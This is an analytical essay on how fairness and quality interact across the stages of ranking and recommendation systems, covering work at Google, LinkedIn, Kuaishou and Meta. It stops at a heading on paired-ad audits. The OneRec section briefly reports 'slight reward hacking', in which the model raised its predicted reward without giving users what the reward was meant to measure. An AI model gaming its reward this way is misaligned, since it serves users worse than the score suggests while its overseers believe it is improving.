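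For this test, the researchers matched margins, the score differences between clicked and unclicked items. This brings a component's own pairwise gap to exactly zero. They later retrained the actual models.

| Component corrected | Gap after correcting logged scores | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | no figure |
| Clicks | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| Satisfaction 1 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Satisfaction 2 | 0.121 | 0.067 |
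| All three | 0.022 | 0.013 |

Two other ways of matching the scores gave similar results. Across all three methods, correcting one component left a gap of 0.074 to 0.126, and correcting all the components left a gap of 0.022 to 0.024.

The effects of the separate corrections added up almost exactly. When the researchers matched margins, group B's accuracy stayed the same, while group A's rose by about 6 points with the click model corrected, 8 with the first satisfaction model corrected and 3.5 with the second corrected, a total of 17.5. Correcting all three together raised A's accuracy by 17.7 points, from 58.6% to 76.3%. This was slightly above B's 74.1%, leaving a gap of 0.022 in A's favour. Composition was therefore good but not perfect, since each component's own gap was zero.

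Margin matching is an optimistic test because it uses information about what each user clicked on, which a live model doesn't have. Matching the scores without that information closed the gap partly by lowering group B's accuracy, which fell from 74.1% to 65.5%, while group A's rose to 67.8%.

A live system usually can't correct scores this way because it doesn't know which group most items belong to. The researchers therefore retrained each model with a penalty for treating the two groups' margins differently. Each team could retrain its own model without coordinating with the others. Retraining only one model left a gap of 0.067 to 0.088, while retraining all three reduced it to 0.013.

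The counterfactual test correctly predicted that fixing all three models would work and that fixing one wouldn't be enough. It was also meant to predict which model to fix first, and it did that badly. It ranked the first satisfaction model as the most valuable to correct and the second as the least, but retraining gave the opposite order. The training data had changed in between and the paper gives no error ranges, so this could be noise. Even so, I wouldn't expect the test to be a reliable guide for a team that could retrain only one model.

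The paper gives no figures for how retraining affected engagement. Beutel and colleagues give them for a similar Google system, in which they retrained a single ranker to help a subgroup that made up about 0.2% of items. Other items' advantage over the subgroup in pairwise accuracy fell from 35.6% to 2.6% after retraining, and overall engagement didn't change in most live experiments. That is encouraging, but changes to so few items could hardly have moved overall engagement.

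### How far the result reaches

Wang and colleagues attribute their success partly to most of the components being correlated. This makes sense, because a model that predicts clicks and one that predicts satisfaction will often rank two items in the same order. We can learn little from the Google result about combining a policy filter with an engagement model. Those two may not be correlated at all, since the posts the filter should remove can be the ones the engagement model scores highest.

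The study also covers only one step of a ranking stack, where several scores for each candidate are multiplied together. It includes no auction and takes the candidates as given. Beutel and colleagues state that their metric assumes retrieval is fair in some sense. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) finds that existing first stages can violate this assumption so badly that the next stage can't repair the result, as in Bower and colleagues' hiring example.

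Another difficulty is that a small overall gap can hide a large one for individual users. *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (Prost, Packer and colleagues, 2022), by several of the same Google researchers, shows how this happens. Suppose a recommender works better for frequent users than for casual ones. For frequent users, relevant items from group A appear at position 3 and those from group B at position 2. For casual users, they appear at positions 8 and 7. Every user sees A's items lower. But if frequent users account for 80% of the cases where A's items are relevant but only 20% of those where B's are, then A's average position is 4 and B's is 6, so A appears to have the advantage.

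Prost and colleagues found such a reversal in a real recommender. Relevant items from one group got less exposure overall, but more when the researchers compared similar users. They classify pairwise metrics as aggregating across users, so Google's 0.013 figure might also combine gaps in opposite directions.

No outside team seems to have repeated the test on another production recommender, which would require access to a company's logged scores. The closest follow-up also comes from Google. *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (Atwood, Tian and colleagues, 2023) studies a policy filter that has a separate classifier for each rule and removes an item if any classifier flags it. The goal is for harmless items from different groups to have the same chance of being removed.

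Their method trains every classifier to have equal error rates across groups on harmless items, meaning items that break none of the rules. If no two classifiers ever flag the same item, the filter's error rate is the sum of the classifiers' rates, so it is also equal across groups. Overlapping flags can make it unequal. Suppose two classifiers each wrongly flag 2% of harmless items in both groups. If they flag different items in group A but the same items in group B, the filter wrongly removes 4% of A's harmless items and only 2% of B's.

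Real classifiers do overlap, but correcting them separately still helped. On a public dataset of online comments, separate correction was more accurate than training one classifier on the combined decision, at the same level of fairness. In the production filter, Atwood and colleagues compared two minority groups' rates of wrongful removal with that of a baseline population. Separate correction reduced the ratios to 65% and 83% of their original values, while a summary measure of accuracy fell by 4%. The paper doesn't give the original ratios, but if both were 2, the groups would still have about 1.3 and 1.7 times the baseline rate.

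Evidence from other kinds of combined systems is mixed. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (2022) reports that choosing the individual models carefully can produce a fair ensemble, a group of models that make one decision together. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that bias can spread among interacting language-model agents and shift the results in ways that the agents' separate behaviour doesn't explain. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes from the worst-case theorems that analysts must examine a system as a whole. The Google study is consistent with that advice, because the researchers had to measure the combined ranking to know that their separate fixes had worked.

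A more recent approach uses the system's final output to correct a single component. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, studied a system that retrieves documents, reranks them and passes the top five to a language model to answer a question. Each question had two correct answers, a man and a woman, and the researchers measured how often the system named only one of them. On eight of nine topics, the woman's article was more likely to be among the five documents, yet on four topics the system named the man more often, so balancing the documents alone would not have balanced the answers. The team retrained the reranker separately for each topic, guided by the language model's answers, and the average gap fell by 51% on one dataset and 40% on another.

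However, measuring the final output requires enough data. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, rebuilt a published classifier that moderates TikTok videos and tested it on 790 clips. The classifier reads only the first 64 word fragments of a clip's text, which covers less of a typical Vietnamese clip than of an English one, a statistically significant difference. In its final decisions, the classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips (17%) whose language it couldn't identify, compared with 4 of 46 (9%) in English, but with so few clips the difference could easily be due to chance.

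## A LinkedIn study of retrieval and score weights in job recommendation

Wang and colleagues corrected three prediction models at Google one by one, but they did not change how candidates were retrieved or how the models' scores were combined. Hsu and colleagues study those two steps. They argue that a job recommender can serve one group of users worse than another even if every prediction model is fair, because unfairness can enter before the models run, in retrieval, or afterwards, in the weights used to combine their scores.

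### The same jobs, valued differently

In the study's model of a ranking stack, retrieval picks a set of jobs for a user. Separate models then predict how likely the user is to view each job, click on it and apply for it. The stack combines these predictions in the usual weighted sum, with the same weights for every user, and shows the job with the highest total.

Each user also has weights, which the platform can't see, for how much a view, a click or an application is worth to them. A job's utility is the sum of the outcomes that actually occur, each multiplied by the user's weight for it. Hsu and colleagues prove that if the predictions are calibrated and the platform's weights are proportional to the user's, the stack picks the best job that retrieval returned. With any other weights, the stack will sometimes pick a worse one, so no single set of weights can be right for two groups with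 different preferences.

In an invented example that leaves out views, the models are perfectly calibrated and both groups click and apply at the same rates. The majority values a click at 1 and an application at 0.5, perhaps because most of its members are only browsing. The minority values a click at 0.5 and an application at 1.

| | Click rate | Application rate | Utility to majority | Utility to minority |
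|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Job B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

If the platform uses the majority's weights, everyone sees job A, which the minority likes less. An auditor who tested the click and application models on each group would still find no errors.

Compromise weights don't necessarily help. If both weights are 0.75, job A still wins by 0.45 to 0.375, and B wins only if clicks get less than 40% of the total weight. Compromise weights can even favor a job that is neither group's first choice. Suppose there is also a job C, with a click rate of 0.45 and an application rate of 0.16. It scores 0.53 with the majority's weights and 0.385 with the minority's, so it is second best for both groups, but it narrowly beats A when the weights are equal.

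### Three terms in the utility gap

The main theorem limits how far apart the two groups' utilities can be. To separate the effect of preferences from other differences, it compares users whose profiles and past behaviour occur in both groups. For each outcome, such as a click, the bound adds three terms:

- **the difference between the groups' preferences × the model's error**
- **the distance from the platform's weight to the majority's preference × the prediction**
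- **the distance from the platform's weight to the minority's preference × the prediction**

Most fairness work tries to reduce the first term by making each model more accurate for each group. But the error is multiplied by the difference in preferences, which engineers can't change. If a model overstates application rates equally for everyone, the mistake does more harm to the group that cares more about applications. The other two terms remain even if the models are perfect. When the platform adopts the majority's weights, the second term is zero and the third accounts for the whole mismatch. With compromise weights, both terms are positive.

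In the example, the actual gap is 0.20, because job A is worth 0.55 to one group and 0.35 to the other. The bound is 0.64. The first term contributes 0.34 of that even though nothing is wrong with the models, because it compares predicted probabilities with yes-or-no outcomes, and a correct prediction of 0.5 is always off by 0.5. With calibrated models these errors cancel out on average, so the first term could be dropped, but the bound would still be 0.30. The bound is useful for finding where unfairness might arise, but much less useful for estimating its size.

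It also gives little guidance on choosing weights. For any weights between those the two groups prefer, the second and third terms add up to the same amount for a given job, which is 0.30 for job A. Changing the weights therefore helps only when it changes which job people see.

### What retrieval leaves out

Teams usually judge retrieval by its recall for one outcome, such as clicks. Recall for clicks is the share of the jobs a user would click on that the retrieval stage returns. Suppose a user would click on ten jobs and apply for one of them. A retrieval stage that returns only the other nine has 90% recall for clicks, but it misses the most important job, the one the user would apply for.

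Hsu and colleagues instead add up the outcomes for each retrieved job, counting one point for a click, one for an application and so on, and score the set by its highest total. The nine jobs score 1, and a set with only the tenth job scores 2. They use the highest total instead of the average because the rest of the stack is meant to find the single best job.

The paper's second theorem uses this measure and assumes that every later model is calibrated and that the platform knows everyone's true preferences. Even then, if retrieval quality is lower by ε for some users, the resulting gap in utility is at least ε times the smallest preference weight.

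The theorem can't be right as printed, because its measure of retrieval quality counts all outcomes equally, while users value some more than others. Suppose a group of users all have the minority's preferences, and retrieval returns only job A for half of them and only job B for the rest. By the proposed measure, retrieval scores 0.6 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, so the theorem predicts that the first half will be at least 0.05 better off. But they are 0.05 worse off, with 0.35 against 0.40. The paper criticises earlier research on composition for treating every outcome as equally important, but its own retrieval measure does the same. Weighting the outcomes by users' preferences would fix this example, but then the retrieval team would need to know those preferences.

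No later stage can show a job that retrieval has dropped, whether or not the theorem applies. If retrieval selects jobs by likely clicks and keeps A but not B, the minority gets a utility of 0.35 even if the platform ranks with the minority's own weights. Improving the rankers or the weights can't recover the 0.05 lost by dropping B.

A similar problem affects the items being recommended, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* proposes a fix within retrieval. The platform sets a target for the number of relevant candidates from each group, say small businesses and large ones. It then takes candidates from the top of each group's ranked list until a cautious estimate, based on past clicks, shows that the target has been met. If the retrieval model underrates small businesses, the rule takes more of their items, so the group still meets its target with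 high probability. The later ranker then has more candidates to score and becomes slower, which gives the platform a reason to fix the retrieval model. In tests on a public Microsoft search dataset, only the paper's two versions of this rule consistently found enough relevant items from every group. The platform still has to judge what the second stage needs in order to set the target.

### Tuning the whole stack as a black box

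Hsu and colleagues propose choosing the weights by testing them on real users, without analyzing individual components. The platform tries one set of weights, measures how each group fares and uses the result to choose the next set.

Companies already tune weights this way for business goals. *Rise of the Machines* (Gupta and Ouyang) describes LinkedIn recommenders, including the one for jobs, that combine single-purpose models through parameters, which engineers often set through slow A/B tests. Facebook's *Bayesian optimization for tuning online systems with A/B tests* (2018) describes the same problem and aims to find good settings in as few tests as possible, because each may take a week or longer.

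Bayesian optimisation does this by fitting a statistical model to the results so far. The model assumes that similar settings give similar results, so testing one setting also provides information about its neighbours. It predicts a result for every untried setting and the uncertainty of each prediction, and the next test uses a setting that looks promising. The method doesn't require any knowledge of what happens inside the stack. Facebook warns that results from live experiments are often very noisy, and that any constraints on the system also have to be estimated from noisy data.

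To include fairness, the method needs a measure of equality between groups. It comes from Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Representation-Aware Experimentation*, also from LinkedIn. With two groups it is

**inequality = (difference between the group averages ÷ their sum)²**

which is 0 when the averages are equal and 1 when one group gets everything. Hsu and colleagues subtract it from 1, so that higher means more equal (although their text still gives 0 as the value for equality). With a population that is 80% majority and 20% minority, the three invented jobs give these results:

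| Weights used | Job shown | Average utility | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's | A to everyone | 0.51 | 0.951 |
| Equal | C to everyone | 0.50 | 0.975 |
| Minority's | B to everyone | 0.36 | 0.996 |
| Each group's own | A to majority, B to minority | 0.52 | 0.975 |

A platform that maximised equality alone would show everyone job B. Each majority user would lose 0.20 and each minority user would gain only 0.05, so most of the improvement in equality would come from making the majority worse off.

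The usual way to avoid that is to maximise utility subject to a minimum level of equality. Hsu and colleagues reject this because the standard method assumes that utility and equality are statistically independent, which they aren't, and because any particular minimum is hard to justify. They instead optimise both at once. Each set of weights is a point on a chart of utility against equality, and the best trade-offs, the points that no other point beats on both, form the Pareto frontier. To find weights likely to push the frontier outwards, they generate ten candidates at a time and test the one with the largest expected gain in equality. This worked better than choosing by utility or at random.

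The search produces several possible trade-offs, and someone still has to choose one. It covers only weights that all users share, so it can't reach the last row of the table, which has the highest average utility and is as equal as showing everyone job C. Separate weights for each group would require the platform to know each user's group, and treating job seekers differently by sex or race could itself be illegal. Weights based on each user's own behaviour might avoid this, if behaviour is a good enough guide to preferences.

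### Tests on films, clothes and electronics

Although the paper is about job recommendation, Hsu and colleagues tested the method on other data because they found no suitable public dataset that records several kinds of user action. They used film ratings from MovieLens, purchases from the clothing shop ModCloth, an electronics dataset and one synthetic dataset. Each dataset had two outcomes to predict, such as whether a user watched a film and whether they liked it, and an 80/20 split between two groups.

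The researchers began with prediction models that were about equally accurate for the majority and minority groups. They measured accuracy with the standard metric, AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For one MovieLens outcome, AUC was 0.780 for the majority and 0.790 for the minority. The largest difference in any dataset was on ModCloth, where AUC was 0.854 for the majority and 0.872 for the minority. The researchers then gave the groups different simulated preferences. In each round, a batch of users arrived, the system fetched 20 items for each user, and the researchers measured the utility of the top-ranked item.

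They compared their method with random search and with Bayesian optimisation for utility alone, over 20 trials of 20 rounds. In every dataset, their method found the most points on the overall Pareto frontier and beat random search on equality by a statistically significant margin. On the electronics data, where changing the weights made little difference, its average utility was slightly lower than random search's, and optimising for utility alone also did worse than random search.

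So the tuner can find fairer weights when unfair weights are the problem. The experiments can't show how common that problem is, because the researchers added the difference in preferences themselves. They also reversed one outcome in both shopping datasets, so that items that did well on one outcome tended to do badly on the other. They considered the original positive correlation unrealistic because a company is unlikely to build two models for essentially the same signal. But Wang and colleagues found that most of the components in Google's production recommender were correlated. When outcomes are positively correlated, different weights often pick the same item, so the choice of weights matters less.

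Tuning could also be too slow. At a week per test, 20 consecutive rounds would take almost five months, and other teams would have retrained many of the models being tuned by then.

### A fairness alarm on live experiments

LinkedIn itself provides better evidence that a collection of changes can unintentionally affect groups differently. The company ran hundreds of A/B tests a day and used the inequality measure to monitor them. In simulations of 1,000 tests, Friedberg and colleagues found that the alarm went off for 74% of the tests that affected two groups differently and for none of the others.

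In 2021, LinkedIn ran more than 100 experiments to get members to visit more often. It kept 2% of members out of every experiment, which let it measure the combined effect. That autumn the alarm went off because the changes had moved men and women further from parity, even though job views and page views had risen overall. Further analysis traced much of the difference to members who had stopped using the site. Among them, men responded more to the changes, while women visited less.

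By January the gap had mostly faded, perhaps because of further changes to the site, though the estimates were still slightly negative. The initiative included much more than ranking, so this isn't a test of the weights. Friedberg and colleagues also caution that men and women may want different things, and that unequal use doesn't prove the product is unfair. The same problem arises in the table of invented jobs, where giving each group its favourite job still leaves their utilities unequal.

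Hsu and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that is relevant to the dormant members. Their model treats each visit as a separate event, but people who get poor recommendations come back less often. If a platform tunes its weights on whoever still visits, the minority's share of the data shrinks and the weights may move further towards the majority. The researchers also note that users may care about things that no model predicts, such as whether they agree with an employer's mission. If one group cares more about these, the stack will serve it worse, and tuning weights on clicks and applications won't fix that. The researchers recommend asking users directly.

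Their framework also addresses fairness only for job seekers, and they leave fairness toward the people or items being ranked to future work. In the example, moving everyone from job A to job B helps the minority but also shifts all the exposure from one employer to another.

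## Experiments where a better model made the whole system worse

Hsu and colleagues kept the prediction models fixed and varied the steps around them. On a working platform, teams also change the models, and they intend each change to be an improvement. Whether a change improves what users see depends on parts of the ranking system that the team making it may never have looked at.

### Changing anything changes everything

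*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, is the classic account of this problem. It describes the maintenance work that teams create for themselves by building quickly. Its central rule is "Changing Anything Changes Everything." If one of a model's twenty inputs shifts, retraining can change how much weight the model puts on the other nineteen. Changes to training data or settings can have the same effect.

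Some of these dependencies build up in layers. Suppose a company has a model that detects scams in posts and now needs one for ads. The quickest solution is a second model that takes the first one's score and learns a small correction to it. Another team then adds a correction for ads in a different country. Each correction depends on the mistakes of the model beneath it, so fixing those mistakes makes the later corrections less accurate. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade, and warn that it can end in "improvement deadlock", where making any single component more accurate makes the system worse.

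Other dependencies are unknown to the teams that create them. When a team writes its model's predictions to a log, engineers elsewhere may start using them without telling anyone, so the model's owner can't warn these "undeclared consumers" about an update. Two systems can also affect each other without exchanging data. If one chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them, improving either one changes what people click on, and therefore the other's training data.

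The paper draws on experience and doesn't measure how often these problems occur. Its warning about silently correcting a badly calibrated input applies directly to content moderation.

### A corrected harm score

Suppose one team's model estimates the probability that an item is harmful, but its scores are twice the true probability, capped at 1. Another team removes every item that scores above 0.6. An item with a true probability of 0.4 scores 0.8, so the rule removes it. After the first team corrects the model, the item scores 0.4 and stays up.

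The rule used to remove anything with more than a 30% chance of being harmful, and now it removes only items above 60%. If 1,000 items each have a true 40% chance of being harmful, about 400 harmful items and 600 harmless ones return to the feed. The second team hasn't changed its code, but its effective objective has drifted entirely because of someone else's component.

The first team's tests would all look good. The ratio of predicted to actual harm improves from about 2 down to 1, and the order of the items is at least as accurate as before.

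Whether the system got worse depends on what the second team wanted. If it chose 0.6 because the results of the rule looked acceptable, it wanted a 30% cut-off and should now lower its threshold to 0.3. If it chose 0.6 because it read the scores as actual probabilities, the rule now works as intended. Demotion has the same problem, because a formula that subtracts a multiple of the harm score now subtracts half as much from this item. In one case at Facebook, a demotion signal had no effect at all.

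### Better depth estimates, worse detection

A new threshold would undo the damage in that example. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked whether an improvement can still backfire after every later model has been retrained to account for it. They call such a change a self-defeating improvement, and produced one in a camera system of the kind used in self-driving cars.

The system's first model compares images from two cameras to estimate disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two images. Nearby points shift more, so a fixed formula can turn disparity into distance. Separate models then use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of the disparity model, one to minimise errors in distance and the other to minimise errors in disparity. The second version had a lower average disparity error, 1.21 instead of 1.28.

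They retrained two types of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on the output of each version. The table gives average precision in three dimensions, where higher is better. The last column shows the detectors' results with the true disparities.

| Detector | Original model | Improved model | True disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
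| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained on nearby people only | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained on nearby people only | 44.10 | 46.14 | 62.16 |

Car detection got worse because the new version, though more accurate within 20 metres, was less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

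That can't explain the pedestrian result, because the test counted only people within 20 metres. Wu and colleagues suspected the training data, which included distant pedestrians whose shapes had become noisier. When they trained on nearby people only, the improved disparity model gave better results with both detectors. But Point-RCNN's score only recovered to 34.20, slightly below the 34.42 it had achieved with the original model and all the training data.

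Wu and colleagues divide the later model's error, beyond the lowest error that any system could achieve, into three parts:

**excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error**

Upstream error is the error that even an ideal later model would make when working from the first model's output. It rose for cars. It would also rise if a model that separates cats from dogs improved by making all dogs look alike, because a later model could then no longer identify breeds. Approximation error arises when the information is there but the later model is too simple to use it. Estimation error arises when the later model could use the information but has too little data to learn how. An update is self-defeating if the total of these three errors rises even though the first model got better at its own task.

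When two models feed a third, the third model's performance also depends on how their outputs combine. The two models' errors may have cancelled out, so that correcting one model exposes the other's errors. Or the improved model's output may become so similar to the other's that the third model gains little from having both. Wu and colleagues suggest that this could happen with models that predict ad clicks and purchases, since nobody can buy through an ad without clicking on it first.

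This result comes from one system and one driving dataset, and the first model improved only slightly. The last column of the table suggests that a much better disparity model would have helped every detector. The danger seems greatest when a small update improves the average by moving errors from one place to another, and most updates to a mature ranking stack are small.

### Retrieval models trained separately

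The closest academic equivalent for recommenders is by Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*. In their setup, several retrieval models each propose one item from their own pool, and a ranker picks one of the proposals to show. The value lost compared with showing the best item splits into two parts:

**total loss = (best item − best candidate) + (best candidate − item shown)**

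Retrieval causes the first part of the loss and the ranker causes the second. In simulations on artificial data and Amazon product data, the combined system did better than its retrieval models alone because the ranker had features that they lacked. On the Amazon data, most of the loss came from retrieval when there were few retrieval models and from the ranker when there were many. Chance explains part of this shift. About 10% of the items were correct answers, so even ten models guessing at random from separate pools would include a correct one about 65% of the time.

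Combining components can help, but Hron and colleagues also prove that the usual ways of training retrieval models separately can fail no matter how much data there is. In one of their examples, three items are worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1 to the user. The first retrieval model has only the first item in its pool, so it always proposes that item. The second chooses between the other two, but it uses only two features, and the first item's values for them are the exact opposite of the third's.

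If the second model trains on data about all three items, it has to fit positive values for both the first item and its opposite, the third, which is impossible. The best compromise predicts 0.375 for the third item, whose true value is 1. The model therefore proposes the second item, whose value it correctly predicts as 0.5. Even a perfect ranker can then do no better than 0.5, while picking items at random would average 0.58.

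Training each model only on its own pool solves this case. But in a similar example with four items, a model trained only on its own pool proposes the worst item, while one trained on all the items proposes the best. Neither rule is safe in general, and the right choice depends on what the other retrieval models do.

To address this, the researchers trained the retrieval models together, so that the models learned which items each should specialise in. This improved accuracy in most of their tests, though not always when training data was scarce. They list their lack of access to a production system as a major limitation.

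### Getting early and late stages to agree

Companies have since measured how well the stages of real systems agree. Besides the experiment on copying weights, Kong and colleagues used public logs from Kuaishou to compare ways of combining predictions. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two stages put items in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

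Two of the learned rankers worked behind the same fixed early stage. The first beat the second on a standard measure of accuracy, by 0.616 to 0.610, but did worse on several others. Its agreement with the early stage was −0.04, compared with 0.45 for the second. The early stage kept only 86% of the ten items that the first ranker scored highest, compared with 97% for the second. A team that chose by the first accuracy measure would have picked the ranker whose top items the early stage was more likely to remove.

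Training both stages together raised the agreement to 0.60. In a nine-week live test, the new method increased total watch time by 0.675%. But joint training also led both stages to favour longer videos, which collect more watch time simply because they are longer. Videos of at least five minutes rose by 25% relative to the baseline. The team then added a correction that compares videos of similar length, which reduced the rise to 3.2%.

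ByteDance aligns its stages by using the late ranker's predictions to train the early one. *OneTrans-V2* reports that the two stages disagree less often than separately trained ones, and that removing this extra training lowered the early ranker's accuracy on clicks by 0.55%.

Stages can score well on all of these agreement measures and still be wrong. If a late ranker overrates scam ads because people click on them, an early ranker trained to imitate it will agree with it and overrate them too. If the stages were less consistent, the early one might have dropped some of those ads by accident.

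### One model in place of the chain

Kuaishou has also tried replacing the whole chain of stages with a single generative model. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that each isolated stage limits how well the next one can do, and reports a 1.6% increase in watch time with the single model. *OneRec Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) adds that the old system had hundreds of competing goals, set by users, creators and the platform, which intervened at different stages. Engineers would patch one problem and cause another elsewhere.

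OneRec gives each video a code of three tokens and generates the code of the next video to show, much as a language model generates text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to choose videos that score highly on a reward model, which combines predicted clicks, likes, viewing and other behavior into one number.

The team tested two versions for a week on the main app and on Kuaishou Lite. One version showed the generative model's top choices. The other generated a larger set of candidates and used the reward model to choose among them.

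| Change from the old system | Generative model alone | Reward model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Time in app, Kuaishou | +0.01% | +0.54% |
| Time in app, Kuaishou Lite | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Likes, Kuaishou | −2.00% | +2.43% |
| Comments, Kuaishou | −1.56% | +5.27% |

Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in time spent as statistically significant, so the model alone roughly matched the old system on that measure, though it did worse on likes and comments. That is impressive for a replacement of the whole chain, but the version that clearly beat the old system has two stages. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that OneRec at its best is again a retrieval stage.

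The comparison also overstated OneRec's advantage over the old system, because OneRec handled requests that Kuaishou had been answering with stored results to save computing power. The gains in time spent shrink to 0.20% and 0.55% when the comparison group always gets fresh results from the old system, so more than half of the headline improvement came from replacing stale recommendations.

Chen and colleagues also found that the training used to improve such models can make them worse at retrieval. They started with language models that had learned to predict shoppers' next purchases from Amazon data, then trained them further using reinforcement learning. On office products, a standard measure of the top ten results rose from 11.59% to 12.55%, but the share of shoppers whose next purchase appeared anywhere in the top 500 fell from 52.84% to 47.69%. The top-500 share also fell on the other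 four datasets, by 0.04 to 1.5 percentage points.

This happens because the data records only one next purchase for each shopper, so the training treats every other suggestion as a mistake. Many shoppers might buy black ink next, for example, so the model suggests it often and the training usually penalises it. Its score then falls even for the shoppers who do buy it. Adding a term that preserves the original order of items outside the sampled suggestions recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points lost on office products and kept the gain at the top of the list. Without that term, an engineer who checked only the top ten would have seen an improvement and passed a worse list to the next team. The study stops at the candidate list, so it doesn't show how the worse list would have affected a later ranker's results.

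### What moves into the reward

A single model removes disagreements between stages over the order of items, but the competing goals remain, and Kuaishou now has to reconcile them in the reward. Engineers adjust weights to push the reward model towards one kind of user action or another, the same choice Hsu and colleagues studied in LinkedIn's weighted sum.

In one test, the team rewarded only the predicted chance that a user would watch a video. Time in the app went from 0.10% below the old system to 0.39% above it, but the number of videos viewed went from 4.18% below to 9.87% below. In another test, a change to the training method raised the predicted reward by 5.6% but time in the app by only about 0.04%. The team attributes this gap to slight reward hacking, meaning that the model scored well without giving users what the reward was supposed to measure.

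As a side effect, reinforcement learning also left the model generating codes that matched no real video more than half the time. The team added a reward for valid codes and at first applied it to the five most likely of 128 candidates. Those five soon became 100% valid, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell, which a check of only the top five would have missed. Rewarding five random candidates instead brought overall validity to 95%.

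The OneRec result closest to a safety property concerns content farms, accounts that mostly repost and clip other people's videos. *OneRec Technical Report* reports that without filtering after the model, content farms' share of exposure rose significantly. The team reduced the reward for these videos whenever their share passed a target, which cut their exposure by 9.59% without hurting watch time. This is an advantage of having one objective, because one change took effect throughout the model. But the team doesn't give the size of the original rise, so the cut may not have reversed it. The method also still depends on identifying content-farm videos, and mistakes in doing so now enter the model through the reward. A lower reward, like demotion, also can't guarantee that a video is excluded.

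The team calls its reward system "very rudimentary". A few months later, *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports a test of rewards based on viewers' behaviour instead. A video counts as a success if the user watched it for longer than most videos of similar length, and as a failure if they marked it as disliked. Compared with the first OneRec, training on the old reward model and training on viewers' behaviour gave similar gains in time spent on the main app, 0.27% and 0.30%. But comments rose by 15.5% with the reward model and by 0.9% with viewers' behaviour.

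The second version of OneRec increased time in the app by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite over the first. In a separate test on 1% of users, it handled every request instead of only some. Likes, comments and similar actions rose by between 9.6% and 29.2%, but views of new videos that had no audience yet fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. The first report had listed exposure for new videos among OneRec's improvements. The drop was unintended, and disagreement between stages cannot explain it.

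### Handing a harm score to another team

Nearly all of these results measure accuracy or engagement. None of the experiments improved a harm detector and then counted the harmful items users saw, so we can't use them to estimate how often a better detector leads to a worse feed. They do show that the owner of a score can't establish that an update is safe by testing the score alone.

Sculley and colleagues recommend publishing each update as a new version and keeping the old one running until the teams that use it have checked the new one. In the harm-score example, the second team could run both versions on a day's items, see that 0.6 on the old scale corresponds to 0.3 on the new one, and change its threshold when it switches. Keeping two versions costs money, and the old one becomes outdated, which matters especially for scams because scammers adapt. Versioning also doesn't protect undeclared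 consumers unless the owner restricts access to the score.

Wu and colleagues suggest keeping outputs calibrated so that their meaning stays the same for later models. If the harm score had been calibrated from the start, 0.6 would always have meant 60%. But calibration wouldn't have prevented the failure in car detection, where the improved model's errors shifted to the cases that most affected the next model.

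The same could happen to a harm score. Suppose spam makes up 90% of violations and scams 10%, and a detector catches 80% of each. An update catches 95% of spam but only 60% of scams, so the overall catch rate rises from 80% to 91.5% while the share of scams that get through doubles. A marketplace team that uses the score to remove fraudulent listings would need to test the new version on scams. It can do that only if someone tells it the score has changed.

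## Meta's housing ads: unequal delivery and a correction inside the auction

US law bans discrimination in housing ads based on race, sex and several other characteristics. Even if a landlord aims an ad at equal numbers of men and women, Facebook may show it mostly to men. Researchers outside the company measured this kind of skew, and the federal government sued over it. Meta then built a correction that adjusts bids in the auction without changing the prediction models. The case shows how parts that look neutral can together produce an unfair result, and it is a rare live test of a fix aimed at the final output.

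### How equal targeting becomes unequal delivery

In this invented example of Meta's auction, the quality score is zero, so an ad's value is its bid times the estimated action rate. A landlord bids $2.00 for a click, and Meta's model predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. The ad's value is 0.06 for a male viewer and 0.04 for a female viewer. If a rival ad has a value of 0.05 for every viewer, the landlord's ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman.

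The predictions may be exactly right, in which case they would pass a calibration test on each group. But the auction has still turned a difference of one percentage point in click rate into an audience with no women.

In real auctions, rivals' values vary, which reduces the effect. If those values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.10, the landlord wins 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women. With equal numbers of auctions for men and women, the audience is 60% male.

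Equalising the predicted click rates would not guarantee equal delivery, because rivals may bid more for women than for men, as in Dwork and Ilvento's theorem on competing advertisers. A multiplier on the landlord's bid can offset either cause, since the platform only needs to know the size and direction of the gap. Multiplying the bid by 1.3 when the viewer is a woman raises the ad's value from 0.04 to 0.052, above the rival's 0.05. With the varied rivals, the ad now wins 52% of the auctions for women, and its audience is about 54% male.

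### Audits with paired ads

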